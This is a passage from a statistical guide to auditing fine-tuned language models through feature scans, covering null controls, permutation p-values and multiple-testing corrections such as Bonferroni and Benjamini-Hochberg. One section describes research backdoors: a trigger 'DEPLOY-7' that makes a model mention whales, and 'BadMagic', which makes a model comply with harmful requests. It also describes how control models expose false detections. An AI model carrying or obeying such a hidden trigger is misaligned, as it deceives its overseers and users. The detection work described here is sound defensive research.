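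These results concern what a network represents. A random network is a poor null for a claim about fine-tuning, because both models in the audit have been trained extensively and would differ from a random one. A closer equivalent would be the base model with random numbers added to its weights, matched in overall size to the fine-tuning update. Even that would be a fairly lenient null, because real updates have structure that random numbers lack. LoRA, for example, restricts an update to a small number of directions.

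Beating a null also does not confirm every claim about a feature. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested the common practice of naming a feature after the concept on which it fires most disproportionately. The researchers accepted a name if the concept was more than four times as common among the feature's activations as in the text overall. This rule correctly rejected all 16 fake features, including random directions and scrambled copies of real features. They then removed each of the most strongly named real features from the model's activations and checked whether predictions of the named concept worsened more than other predictions. That happened for 45 per cent of the features they could evaluate, compared with 0.5 per cent of matched controls. The names therefore carried real information, but more than half of them failed the removal test.

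### Comparing with another fine-tune

A benign fine-tune shows what ordinary training does to the features. The auditor trains the same base model on harmless data with the same method, number of examples, number of steps and learning rate, then runs the scan on the result. In the Llama and Qwen study described earlier, the benign fine-tune used good medical advice, and it strengthened many of the same features as training on bad medical advice.

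The harmless data should also be about as narrow as the suspect data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. The traces of that training in the models' activations were far stronger than the traces of ordinary chat training. If an auditor used broad chat data as the null, almost any narrow fine-tune would stand out, including a harmless one about baking.

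The strictest null is a model trained in the same way as the suspect model, but without the behaviour being tested. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built such controls for five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. One of their models brought up whales whenever the prompt contained the string "DEPLOY-7", and another complied with harmful requests that contained the word "BadMagic". The control for each backdoor was trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. Replacing the bad answers is better than deleting those examples, because both models then get the same amount of training and the same exposure to the trigger, and differ only in how they learned to respond to it.

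The researchers compared the models with their base using several diffing methods, each producing a ranked list of 72,558 words. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the words associated with the hidden behaviour high in the control, so those detections held up. Two other apparent successes failed the comparison with the control.

The first case concerned the BadMagic model trained with LoRA. The best method ranked a word related to refusal first, but such words ranked just as high for the control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests. The result showed that training had affected refusal, but not whether a trigger switched it off. The second case concerned a method designed to find the trigger itself. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the backdoors, but it also ranked the trigger high in the controls, because both models had learned to recognize it.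 Comparing the backdoored models only with the base model would have made both results look like backdoor detections.

This control cannot distinguish a backdoor from harmless training on the same subject. As Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same words at the top of the list. They also trained each backdoored model only once, so their results do not show how much the rankings vary between runs. Outside auditors often cannot build this control, because it requires the training data and a suspicion about which part caused the change. A developer who does not suspect a particular part can leave out one source of data at a time.

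### Turning a null into p-values

A null comparison produces scores, and the simplest way to get a p-value from them is to count. Suppose the auditor has B null scores for a feature, from B shuffles or B control runs, and b of them are at least as large as the score from the real comparison. Then:

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The ones are there because the real score also counts as a draw. As with the reruns by Chen and colleagues, if the null hypothesis is true, the real score is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact for shuffles if they all effectively differ from one another and from the real arrangement.

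Much software leaves out the ones and reports b/B. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that this understates most p-values by about 1/B and can give a p-value of exactly zero. In the invented scan with 1,000 shuffles, about 99 of the 99,500 unchanged features would have real scores above all their shuffled scores. Using b/B would give each of them p = 0, which passes any correction for multiple testing, so the auditor would report them all.

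Counting how many shuffles match the real result can also test the whole dictionary at once. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the largest difference in any feature's mean activation between two conditions was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles of the condition labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so p = 1/201, or just under 0.005. Comparing maxima already accounts for the number of features. However, dividing each difference by the feature's own variation made the scores larger with shuffled labels than with real ones, because reconstruction noise dominated the variation under shuffling.

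Shuffles take little compute, so an auditor comparing two particular checkpoints can run thousands. Studying a training recipe requires control runs, which take much more compute. With 20 control runs, a feature's p-value cannot be lower than 1/21, or 0.048, however far its score is above the control scores. About 4,740 of the 99,500 unchanged features would reach this minimum by chance, and no correction could separate them from the real changes because their p-values would be the same. Getting a single feature's p-value down to 0.0000005 would take about 2 million control runs.

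### Pooling null scores across features

An auditor can get around this limit by pooling the null scores of all the features. Twenty control runs with 100,000 features each give 2 million null scores, and comparing each real score with all of them allows p-values as low as 0.0000005. Pooling assumes that all unchanged features have the same null distribution once the auditor has divided each feature's change by its standard error.

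Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 features have null scores twice as spread out as the rest. If training changed nothing, about 52 features would score above 4 or below −4, and a null pooled across all features would predict that total correctly. But about 45 of the 52 would come from the noisy 1,000. A noisy feature with a score of 4 has a true p-value of about 0.046, while the pooled null gives it 0.0005. Pooling can therefore give a good estimate of how many entries on a list are false, yet give badly wrong p-values for individual features. Pooling only features with similar firing rates helps, because they are more likely to have similar noise.

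The two million scores come from only 20 runs, and an oddity in one run can shift thousands of related features together, so they provide less evidence than two million independent scores would.

### Estimating the null from the scan itself

The statistician Bradley Efron proposed an empirical null, which requires no control runs. If most features are unchanged, they account for almost all the z-scores in the middle of the histogram. The auditor fits a normal curve to the middle and uses it as the null instead of the standard normal curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A simple version uses the median z-score as the mean of the fitted curve. To get the standard deviation, it divides the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles by 1.349, which is the same distance for a standard normal curve.

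For example, suppose the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a scan's z-scores are −0.71, 0.30 and 1.31. The empirical null has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 2.02/1.349, or about 1.5. A feature with a z-score of 4 is (4 − 0.30)/1.5 = 2.47 standard deviations from the centre, so its p-value is 0.014, whereas the theoretical null would give 0.00006. If 99,500 unchanged features followed the empirical null, about 880 of them would have z-scores above 4 or below −4, compared with the six or so that the theoretical null predicts.

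An empirical null can also be narrower than the theoretical one. In the 2015 study, Eklund and colleagues found that one program's scores had a variance of 0.67 on null data instead of 1. The theoretical null was too wide for those scores and made the tests very conservative, so an empirical null would have helped the program detect more real effects.

An empirical null works only if the middle of the histogram accurately predicts the tails, where researchers decide which features have changed. If unchanged features sometimes produce outliers, as the genes in Li's study did, the fitted curve will give those outliers p-values that are far too small. An empirical null also can't distinguish a biased measurement from a slight real increase in most features. Either could produce a median of 0.30, and the method subtracts it in both cases.

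### When real changes get into the null

In the original invented scan, the 500 changed features barely affect the empirical null, whose estimated mean and standard deviation are both off by only 0.006. But suppose training had slightly changed half the features, some up and some down, so that the z-scores of the changed half had a standard deviation of 1.8. The estimated standard deviation of the null would then be about 1.31. A feature with a z-score of 4 would get a p-value of 0.002 instead of 0.00006, because the empirical null would include the widespread change as if it were noise.

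This may suit an auditor who wants to know which features changed more than a typical feature, but the p-value no longer tests whether a feature changed at all. A histogram can be unusually wide because the standard errors are too small or because the training had broad effects, and the auditor cannot tell which from the histogram alone. Comparing random halves of the text can help, since real changes common to all the documents cancel out, but standard errors that are too small still widen the histogram.

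Shuffling the "before" and "after" labels also widens the null distribution for features that truly changed. Such a feature has large differences between its two measurements, and reversing their signs at random spreads out its null scores. For a feature with a z-score of z over D independent documents, the spread grows by a factor of √(1 + z²/D). With z = 4 and 500 documents, the null is only 1.6 per cent too wide, but with 20 documents it is 34 per cent too wide, which shrinks a z-score of 4 to about 3.

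A control run can include the suspect data without the auditor's knowledge. If a developer removes one file of bad medical advice but overlooks a near-copy in another, the control model will learn the same behaviour. The relevant features will then change in both runs, and the auditor will wrongly attribute their change to ordinary training. Before relying on a control, the auditor should search its training data for copies or near-copies of the removed material and test whether the control model shows the behaviour.

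## Choosing an error rate and setting the threshold

Once a null comparison has given every feature a p-value, the auditor must decide how small a p-value must be to put a feature on the list. The standard rules for this limit different kinds of error. Below, m is the number of features tested and α is the error rate the auditor will accept. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, warns that choosing α after seeing the data can invalidate the rule's guarantee on the error rate, so the auditor should fix α beforehand.

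### The rules, worked on ten p-values

The Bonferroni method reports every feature with p ≤ α/m. Each unchanged feature has at most an α/m chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes (the FWER) is at most α. This holds no matter how the features depend on one another.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never reports fewer features. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on. The auditor stops at the first p-value above its threshold and reports only the features before it.

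The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) limits the FDR instead:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with kα/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Report the k features with the smallest p-values, including any that missed their own thresholds along the way.

Here are the thresholds for ten invented p-values with α = 0.05. The last column holds q-values, explained below.

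| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | BH threshold | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.48 |
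| 10 | 0.91 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.55 |

Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.005 and reports one feature. Holm reports two, because the second p-value, 0.0053, is below its threshold, and stops at the third. BH reports five. The fourth p-value is above its threshold of 0.020, but BH still includes it because the fifth meets its threshold of 0.025.

BH allows for the possibility that all m features are unchanged. Storey and Tibshirani instead estimate the unchanged share, π₀, from the data. The p-values of unchanged features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of changed features cluster near 0, so nearly all the large p-values come from unchanged features. The estimate is the number of p-values above a cutoff λ, divided by m(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, three of the ten p-values are above the cutoff, so the estimate is 3/(10 × 0.5) = 0.6.

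A feature's q-value is the lowest estimated FDR of any list that includes it. A list that ends at rank k has an estimated FDR of π₀ × m × p/k, where p is the k-th p-value. For the list ending at rank 5, this is 0.6 × 10 × 0.024/5 = 0.029. For the list ending at rank 4, it is 0.033, but adding the fifth feature lowers it to 0.029, so the fourth feature's q-value is also 0.029. At an FDR of 3 per cent, BH would report two of these features and the q-value rule would report five.

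Ten p-values are far too few to estimate π₀ reliably, but thousands can be enough. Storey and Tibshirani reanalysed 3,170 genes in two genetic types of breast tumour and estimated that 67 per cent did not differ between the types, so at least a third did. The original researchers had used strict p-value cut-offs and were willing to claim only 9 to 11 genes.

The local false discovery rate is the probability that a feature with one particular score is unchanged. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, defines it as

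fdr(z) = π₀ f₀(z) / f(z)

where f₀ is the density of z-scores among unchanged features and f is the density among all features. In a study of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer, 17 genes had z-scores between 3.1 and 3.3, where Efron expected 2.68 unchanged ones. That puts the local FDR at 2.68/17, or 16 per cent. A smooth curve fitted to the whole histogram gave 24 per cent at the same point, which is a fair indication of how rough such estimates are. Efron reports genes with a local FDR of at most 20 per cent, and admits that the figure is subjective.

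### Why Benjamini–Hochberg works

BH keeps the false discovery rate within the chosen limit when the p-values of unchanged features are independent of one another and of the p-values of changed features, even though each feature's threshold depends on how many others pass. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Ruodu Wang, 2022) gives a short proof.

An unchanged feature on a list of r features contributes 1/r to the false discovery proportion. Let r′ be the length of the list BH would return if that feature's p-value were replaced with 0. If the feature was already on the original list, lowering its p-value doesn't change the list, so r = r′. The feature is therefore on the original list exactly when its real p-value is at most αr′/m.

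r′ depends only on the other features, so by independence it carries no information about this feature's p-value. The chance that the p-value is small enough is αr′/m. Multiplying by the contribution of 1/r′ cancels the length of the list and leaves α/m. Summing this over the m₀ unchanged features gives an FDR of exactly αm₀/m. In the invented scan with α = 10 per cent, that is 9.95 per cent.

Real features are not independent. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) concerns correlated two-sided tests, the kind a scan usually runs. A stricter version of the procedure, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between tests but has less power to detect real changes.

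### The invented scan under each rule

| Rule | z-score cut-off | Reported | False | Real changes found, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05, uncorrected | ±1.96 | 5,465 | 4,975 | 490 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | ±5.03 | 76 | 0.05 | 76 |
| BH, 5% | ±3.78 | 308 | 15 | 293 |
| BH, 10% | ±3.56 | 372 | 37 | 335 |
| BH, 20% | ±3.31 | 472 | 94 | 378 |
| Local FDR at most 20% | 3.67 | 327 | 12 | 315 |

Holm gives almost the same results as Bonferroni here. After 76 reported features, its threshold has risen by less than 0.1%, enough to add about one extra feature every 60 scans. The q-value rule also gives almost the same results as BH, because π₀ is 0.995. The estimate of π₀ would imply about 500 changed features, but with a standard error of about 315, so it could hardly distinguish this scan from one in which nothing had changed.

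BH automatically adapts its cut-off to the number of real changes. If training had changed 50,000 features instead of 500, the cut-off for BH at 10 per cent would have been near 1.95. The q-value rule would have a larger advantage over BH in that case, because with π₀ at 0.5 it would behave like BH at 20 per cent while keeping the FDR at 10 per cent.

### An error rate for a list is not an error rate for its members

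The list from BH at 10 per cent contains about 37 false discoveries, of which about 18 have negative z-scores. Every real change in this scan is an increase, so practically every reported decrease is false, compared with only about 5 per cent of the reported increases. An auditor who kept only the decreases, to look for suppressed safety features, would therefore be wrong to assume that 90 per cent of them were real.

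Discoveries with higher scores are also more reliable. For a positive z-score in the invented scan, the odds that the feature changed are e^(4z − 8)/199, where the exponential is the ratio of the two normal densities and 199 is the number of unchanged features for each changed one. The chance that the feature is unchanged is about 0.1 per cent at z = 5, 6 per cent at z = 4 (even though the p-value there is 0.00006) and 28 per cent at the cut-off of 3.56. In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) reran the simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper and found settings where BH held the FDR at 5 per cent but the last discovery on the list was false more than 30 per cent of the time.

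They propose a rule that limits this last error directly. It reports the k features with the smallest p-values, where k minimises p(k) − kα/m. Here p(k) is the k-th smallest of the m p-values, and p(0) = 0. For the ten p-values above with α = 0.05, k = 2, so the rule keeps only two of the five features that BH reports. If the p-values are independent and smaller ones are always stronger evidence, the chance that the last reported feature is false is at most α.

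An entry chosen because it is alarming can be more likely to be false than the last entry on the list. Suppose that 2 per cent of the unchanged features concern deception, but training mostly altered formatting, so only one of the 500 changed features does. The BH list then contains on average 0.74 false deception features and 0.67 real ones. A deception feature on the list therefore has a 52 per cent chance of being false, even though the false discovery rate for the whole list is controlled at 10 per cent.

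Favourable prior odds can also lower a feature's local FDR. In Efron's example, a gene has a local FDR of 40 per cent when 90 per cent of genes are unchanged. If earlier research gave this gene an even chance of being involved, its odds of being unchanged would fall ninefold and its local FDR would become 6.9 per cent. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to comments on the paper, Efron (2008) accepts the suggestion to use the ordinary FDR to choose the list and the local FDR to grade its entries. The quality of the grading depends on how accurately the densities are estimated, and *MultipleTesting.com*, a guide for life scientists, cautions that the local FDR is generally hard to estimate precisely.

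Hemerik describes another way to let people choose after seeing the results. Some methods give a lower bound on the number of real effects in every possible subset, with 95 per cent confidence that all the bounds hold at once. For 4,088 bacterial genes that might affect vitamin production, one such method gave a lower bound of 90 real discoveries among the 100 genes with the smallest p-values. An auditor could compute the same kind of bound for the deception features, or for all the decreases. To conclude that a single feature changed, though, the auditor would need evidence as strong as an FWER method requires.

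### Which rate for which use

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the natural choice for a shortlist that people will check, because controlling the family-wise error rate (FWER) is often too strict, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes of gene studies.

A public claim about one alarming feature needs more protection against false positives, because somebody will have picked that feature from the list for being alarming. With Bonferroni or Holm at 5 per cent, there is a 95 per cent chance that the list has no false entries, but in the invented scan these methods miss 424 of the 500 changes. A developer can avoid most of these misses by choosing the feature from a longer list and testing it on fresh data.

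FDR control offers less protection. If training changed nothing, BH at 10 per cent still produces a list of only false discoveries in up to one scan in ten. Even when there are real changes, an FDR of 10 per cent guarantees only that the chance that at least half the list is false is no more than 20 per cent.

### The price of a miss and of a false alarm

Jiralerspong and Bricken argued that false alarms are tolerable because missing a danger is worse than making an unnecessary check. Soloff and colleagues show how to turn such a comparison into a threshold. If a false discovery does ω times as much harm as a true one does good, the auditor should report a feature only when its local FDR is at most 1/(1 + ω).

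Suppose that catching a dangerous change is worth 500 reviews. Most real changes are harmless. If one in 100 is dangerous, finding a real change is worth five reviews on average, or four after subtracting the review it requires. A false alarm wastes one review, so ω = 1/4 and the auditor should accept a local FDR of up to 80 per cent. In the invented scan, the auditor would therefore report features with z-scores above 2.98. The list would have about 568 entries, made up of 423 of the 500 real changes and 145 false alarms.

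The overall FDR of that list is only 26 per cent, although its last entries are four times as likely to be false as real. Soloff and colleagues stress this difference between the error rate of a whole list and that of its last entries. An auditor who would just break even on a list that is 10 per cent false should want an FDR below 10 per cent. One who is happy with an FDR of 10 per cent must be willing to accept some entries with a higher chance of being false.

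The cut-off in this example depends heavily on the value given to a real change. If every real change were worth 1,000 reviews, the cut-off would fall to about 1.6 and the list would grow to about 6,000 features, 5,500 of them false. Reviewing them would take 24,000 hours.

Even the list of 568 needs about 2,270 hours of review, more than one person works in a year. If reviewers have less time than that, false alarms will take up time needed for real changes, as in the crosscoder example earlier. Reviewers may also become less attentive. If they recognised 95 per cent of the real changes on the BH list of 372 but only 75 per cent on the list of 568, they would catch about 318 with either list, and the longer one would take an extra 780 hours. Those percentages are invented, but an audit team could measure its own by slipping features with known changes into the queue. A team whose reviewers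 cannot keep up gains more from shortening each review than from loosening the threshold.

### Using what is known before the scan

An auditor can find more changes at the same error rate by leaving out features that almost never fire. *RNA-Seq workflow*, a guide to gene-activity data, recommends a similar step for genes with very low counts, which it removes before correcting for multiple testing because noise would hide any effect in them. Suppose half of the 100,000 features in the invented scan fired too rarely to reveal a change, and all 500 detectable changes were in the other half. If the auditor dropped the rare features, BH at 10 per cent would find about 372 real changes instead of 335.

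The filter must not use the difference being tested. Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, show that some published combinations of filter and test fail to control the error rate. van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, trace the bias to filters that remove unchanged genes unevenly across the range of p-values. A feature's total firing rate across both models is a reasonable filter.

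Filtering features by how much they changed, then applying BH only to those kept, breaks its control of false discoveries. Suppose training changed nothing, and an auditor keeps the 1,000 features with the smallest p-values and applies BH as if they were the whole scan. The largest p-value among them is about 0.01. BH at 10 per cent compares it with 0.1 and reports all 1,000. Several of the published scans described earlier keep the top 1,000 or so features by change, but they avoid this problem because they then test something else, usually the effect of steering.

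Unlike filtering, weighting excludes no features. *Weighted multiple testing procedures in genome-wide association studies* explains how to multiply each feature's threshold by a weight while keeping the average weight at 1. Suppose the auditor lists 1,000 features related to deception or sabotage before the scan and gives each a weight of 50. The other 99,000 then get a weight of about 0.5. With a Bonferroni correction at 5 per cent, the chance of detecting a real change rises from 15 to 42 per cent for a listed feature and falls from 15 to 12 per cent for any other. *Using eQTL weights to improve power for genome-wide association studies*, a study of childhood asthma, notes that poorly chosen weights usually reduce power only slightly.

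*Improving Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies with Weighted False Discovery Rate Control* (Lin and Lee, 2012) recommends weights especially when few effects are real, because FDR control may then gain little over Bonferroni. Software can also learn the thresholds from other information about each test. *Fast and covariate-adaptive method amplifies detection power in large-scale multiple hypothesis testing* (Zhang, Xia and Zou, 2019) reports that such a method found 32 per cent more links between genetic variants and gene activity than BH did at the same FDR.

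Testing groups of features before individual features helps when many related features each change a little. Suppose the auditor sorts the dictionary into 1,000 groups of 100 by meaning, and training changed 20 features in one group, with z-scores centred on 2. If the auditor tests every feature individually with a Bonferroni correction at 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 2.5 per cent. Adding up the squared z-scores in each group and testing the 1,000 sums gives about a 75 per cent chance of detecting the group.

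The auditor can then say that something in the group changed, but not which features did. The auditor has to choose the groups before the scan. The calculation also assumes that features within a group are independent, and Hemerik warns that tests based on sums tend to report too many findings when the tests are positively dependent. Related features will often rise and fall together, so the auditor should get the null distribution of each sum from shuffled data instead of a formula.

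### Scanning every checkpoint or release

A developer may repeat the scan on every release. If nothing ever changed and each scan used BH at 10 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 releases would be 88 per cent. The developer cannot divide α by the number of scans, because nobody knows how many there will be.

Online FDR methods set each threshold using only the results so far. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) describes one called LORD++ as the online counterpart of BH. The user chooses weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on that never increase and sum to 1, and a starting budget w₀ below α. The threshold for test t is

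α_t = γ_t w₀ + (α − w₀) γ_(t − τ₁) + α × [γ_(t − τ₂) + γ_(t − τ₃) + …]

where τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the times of earlier discoveries. Thresholds shrink while nothing turns up, and each discovery adds to the budget, since a longer list of discoveries can absorb more false ones.

With one test per release, α = 0.10, w₀ = 0.05 and γ_i = 1/(i(i + 1)), the first three thresholds are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. The fourth is 0.0025 if the third test finds no change, and 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0275 if it finds one.

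SAFFRON, a related method, estimates how much of the budget went to tests where nothing changed. *SAFFRON* (2018) likens the method's relation to LORD to the relation between Storey's method and BH. According to *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018), SAFFRON can make more discoveries than LORD++ when a good share of the effects are real and strong.

These methods have two weaknesses in a series of audits. First, their guarantee originally required independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extended it to positive dependence between nearby tests, but scans that compare every checkpoint with the same base model on the same text share much of their noise even when they are far apart in the series. Second, harmless discoveries also add to the error budget for later tests. Nearly every release changes how a model formats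 its answers, and a run of such findings would loosen the threshold for a later test about deception. A separate budget for the features that matter avoids this.

### Reading an empty list

According to Hemerik, we make no claim when a test doesn't reject its null hypothesis, so an empty list is evidence of no change only if the scan could have found one. The scan is least likely to find a change of a given size when it is the only one. Suppose training changed a single feature, with a z-score centred on 4 as in the invented scan. With no other discoveries, BH at 10 per cent requires p ≤ 0.000001, or a z-score of about 4.89, and would miss that feature 81 per cent of the time. Among 500 real changes, the same feature would have a 67 per cent chance of making the list, because detecting the others lowers the z-score required.

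A scan can also report nothing when there are many changes but they are all weak. If the 500 changes had z-scores centred on 2, BH at 10 per cent would report nothing in more than a quarter of scans, and Bonferroni at 5 per cent would report nothing in about half. Something similar happened in the prostate study, where Efron estimated that about 420 genes differed but BH at 10 per cent reported only 60. He calculated that repeating the whole study would produce a list that barely overlapped with the first.

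A global test checks only whether anything changed, so it can detect a change even when no particular feature can be identified as changed. With 500 changes centred on 2, about 5,233 features would have p < 0.05, compared with 5,000 if nothing had changed. If the features are independent, this excess is 3.4 standard deviations. The evidence is fragile, though, because standard errors only 1 per cent too small would produce the same excess.

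To claim that nothing important changed, the auditor has to reverse the hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes that at least one feature changed by more than some amount δ. The auditor rejects it only if, for every feature, the absolute value of the estimated change plus 1.64 standard errors is below δ. No correction for multiple testing is needed, because every feature must pass, and a feature that changed by more than δ has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing its own test.

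Among 100,000 unchanged features, one will typically reach a z-score of about 4.5 in one direction or the other. Even a scan that finds no changes can therefore rule out only changes larger than about 6.1 standard errors. If the standard error is 2 per cent of a typical activation's length, the auditor can say that no feature in the dictionary moved by more than about 12 per cent of that length on the text tested. If steering experiments show that a 5 per cent push is enough to change the model's behaviour, that assurance is too weak, and the scan needs about six times as many independent documents.

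## Allowing for dependence between features

The figures so far for the invented scan assume that the noise in each feature's score is independent of the noise in the others, but in a real dictionary it isn't. If an unchanged feature for ovens scores 4 by chance, the features for recipes and ingredients probably score high too.

### Why scores move together

Every score comes from the same sample of text. If the sample happens to include documents on which the two models differ a lot, those documents raise the scores of all the features active in them. Features for concepts that occur together, such as judges and courtrooms, therefore share most of this sampling error. This is separate from the correlation between tokens in the same document, which affects the standard error of a single feature's score.

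The dictionary adds dependence. It may split one concept over several narrower latents that all respond to the same shift, or contain two latents with almost the same direction. Scores for features with unrelated meanings can also be correlated, because their directions overlap. Suppose an auditor scores each feature by the average change in activations along its direction. If the model's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, all 100,000 scores are computed from the same 4,096 average changes. The noise in these averages usually occupies far fewer dimensions. If it were spread evenly over k dimensions, and the features pointed in random directions within them, the typical correlation between two scores would be 1/√k, or 0.1 for 100 dimensions.

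If training changes the length of the activation vectors by different amounts in different documents, all the scores rise and fall together from one sample of text to the next.

Correlations can also be negative. A BatchTopK dictionary limits how many latents are active, so one latent can become active only by displacing another. When two latents split a concept, text that shifts from activating one to activating the other lowers the first latent's score and raises the second's.

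An auditor can measure the dependence between two features by computing how much each one changes on every document, then correlating the two sets of changes across documents. With 500 documents, chance alone produces correlations of about ±0.045, so only values further from zero are informative.

### What the guarantees require

Dependence between features does not change the expected number of false reports at a fixed threshold. The invented scan still yields 4,975 on average at p < 0.05, and Bonferroni and Holm still control the family-wise error rate. But BH sets its threshold using all the scores, so its guarantee on the false discovery rate can fail when the scores are dependent.

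Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that BH still controls the false discovery rate under a condition called positive regression dependence. Under this condition, a higher score for any unchanged feature never makes high scores for the other features less likely. For one-sided tests with normally distributed scores, the condition holds if no unchanged feature's score is negatively correlated with any other feature's score. The changed features can be related to one another in any way.

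Displacement between latents breaks this condition, and two-sided tests can break it even when every correlation is positive. Suppose an unchanged feature has a correlation of 0.5 with a changed feature whose scores centre on 4. The changed feature's expected score is 5.5 if the unchanged feature scores 3, but only 2.5 if the unchanged feature scores −3. The unchanged feature's p-value is 0.0027 in both cases, so the same small p-value can accompany either stronger or weaker evidence that the other feature changed.

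For about twenty years, most statisticians who studied the question believed that BH controlled the FDR for two-sided normal tests even when the tests were dependent. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* disproved this in July 2026 with a counterexample found by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. In the counterexample, a hidden factor raises the scores of the unchanged features while lowering those of the changed ones, and the FDR exceeds 1.04 per cent at a target of 1 per cent.

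Dependence can push the FDR further above its target. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that at a target of 10 per cent the worst-case FDR is at least 12.1 per cent for two-sided tests and 15.2 per cent for one-sided tests, and it may be higher. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, proved that the inflation cannot grow indefinitely with the number of tests if correlations fade with distance in some ordering of the features. This result is of little practical use to an auditor. A shift that moves all the features together creates correlations that do not fade with distance, and with a 10 per cent target and no real changes, the lowest upper limit they calculate for the FDR is 97 per cent.

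Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter procedure (BY) works under any dependence. It is BH with α divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about ln m + 0.58. For 100,000 features the sum is 12.1, so BY at 10 per cent is the same as BH at 0.83 per cent. In the original invented scan, switching from BH to BY raises the cut-off from 3.56 to 4.32 and shrinks the list from about 372 features to about 189. On average, fewer than two of the 189 are false, but BY misses 148 real changes that BH finds. BY protects against joint distributions that Shang and Guo note are far from Gaussian.

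### When the average hides the extremes

A rise in the FDR from 10 to 12 per cent would hardly matter to someone checking a shortlist. Variation between scans matters much more, and it can be extreme even when BH controls the FDR. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses*, a set of notes from MIT's mathematics department, gives the simplest case, in which all the tests are copies of one test of a true null hypothesis. If an auditor unknowingly tested one unchanged feature under 100,000 names, BH at 10 per cent would report nothing in 90 per cent of scans and 100,000 false discoveries in the other 10 per cent, so the FDR would be exactly 10 per cent.

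For a less extreme case, suppose the 99,500 unchanged features in the invented scan form 199 groups of 500 near-copies. Members of a group always have the same z-score, while the groups and the 500 changed features are all independent. BH at 10 per cent still has an FDR of 9.95 per cent. In about five scans out of six, the list has some 330 entries, all of them real. In the sixth, at least one group passes and adds all 500 members to the list, so at least about 57 per cent of the list is false. If all the features were independent, the false share would be between 7 and 13 per cent in 95 per cent of scans.

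Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, found the same pattern in biological data. They analysed simulated data and real data with shuffled group labels, so every null hypothesis was true. BH at 5 per cent reported nothing in over 95 per cent of their DNA methylation datasets, but in some of the others it reported as many as 20 per cent of all features. In data on about 65 small molecules from the body's metabolism, it sometimes reported as many as 85 per cent.

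Kanduri and colleagues wrote their paper to warn that hundreds of findings can all be false, which analysts tend to assume cannot happen. In one dataset of gene activity with many false findings, the falsely reported genes were far more correlated with one another than randomly chosen genes were. An auditor can make the same comparison for reported features. If 500 of them rise and fall together across documents, they provide about as much evidence as one.

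An auditor cannot see the false discovery proportion in a real scan, but a wide middle in the histogram of z-scores is another warning that it may be high. Efron simulated 3,000 scores, of which 300 were real effects, and gave the other 2,700 the degree of correlation found in a breast-tumour study, equivalent to genes falling into ten independent groups with a correlation of 0.5 within each. Over 1,000 simulations, BH at 10 per cent produced an average false discovery proportion of 9.1 per cent. The average was only 3 per cent in the 50 simulations where the middle of the histogram was narrowest, and 29 per cent in the 50 where it was widest.

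In the tumour data, BH at 10 per cent selected 107 genes with the standard normal null and none with an empirical null fitted to the wide histogram. Storey and Tibshirani had estimated that at least a third of the genes differed in these tumours. Correlation between genes may not be the only reason the histogram is wide. Efron also found that some of the tissue samples were correlated with one another, which makes the standard errors too small.

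However, an empirical null can overcorrect for correlation. *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise* (2018) describes 10,000 correlated null scores whose histogram resembled a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.6. Such a curve would put about 43 scores beyond the Bonferroni threshold, but no score was that extreme. Correlation had widened the shoulders of the histogram but barely changed the far tails. An auditor who fits a wide normal curve to the middle may therefore dismiss a feature whose extreme score is good evidence of change.

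### Shuffling whole documents

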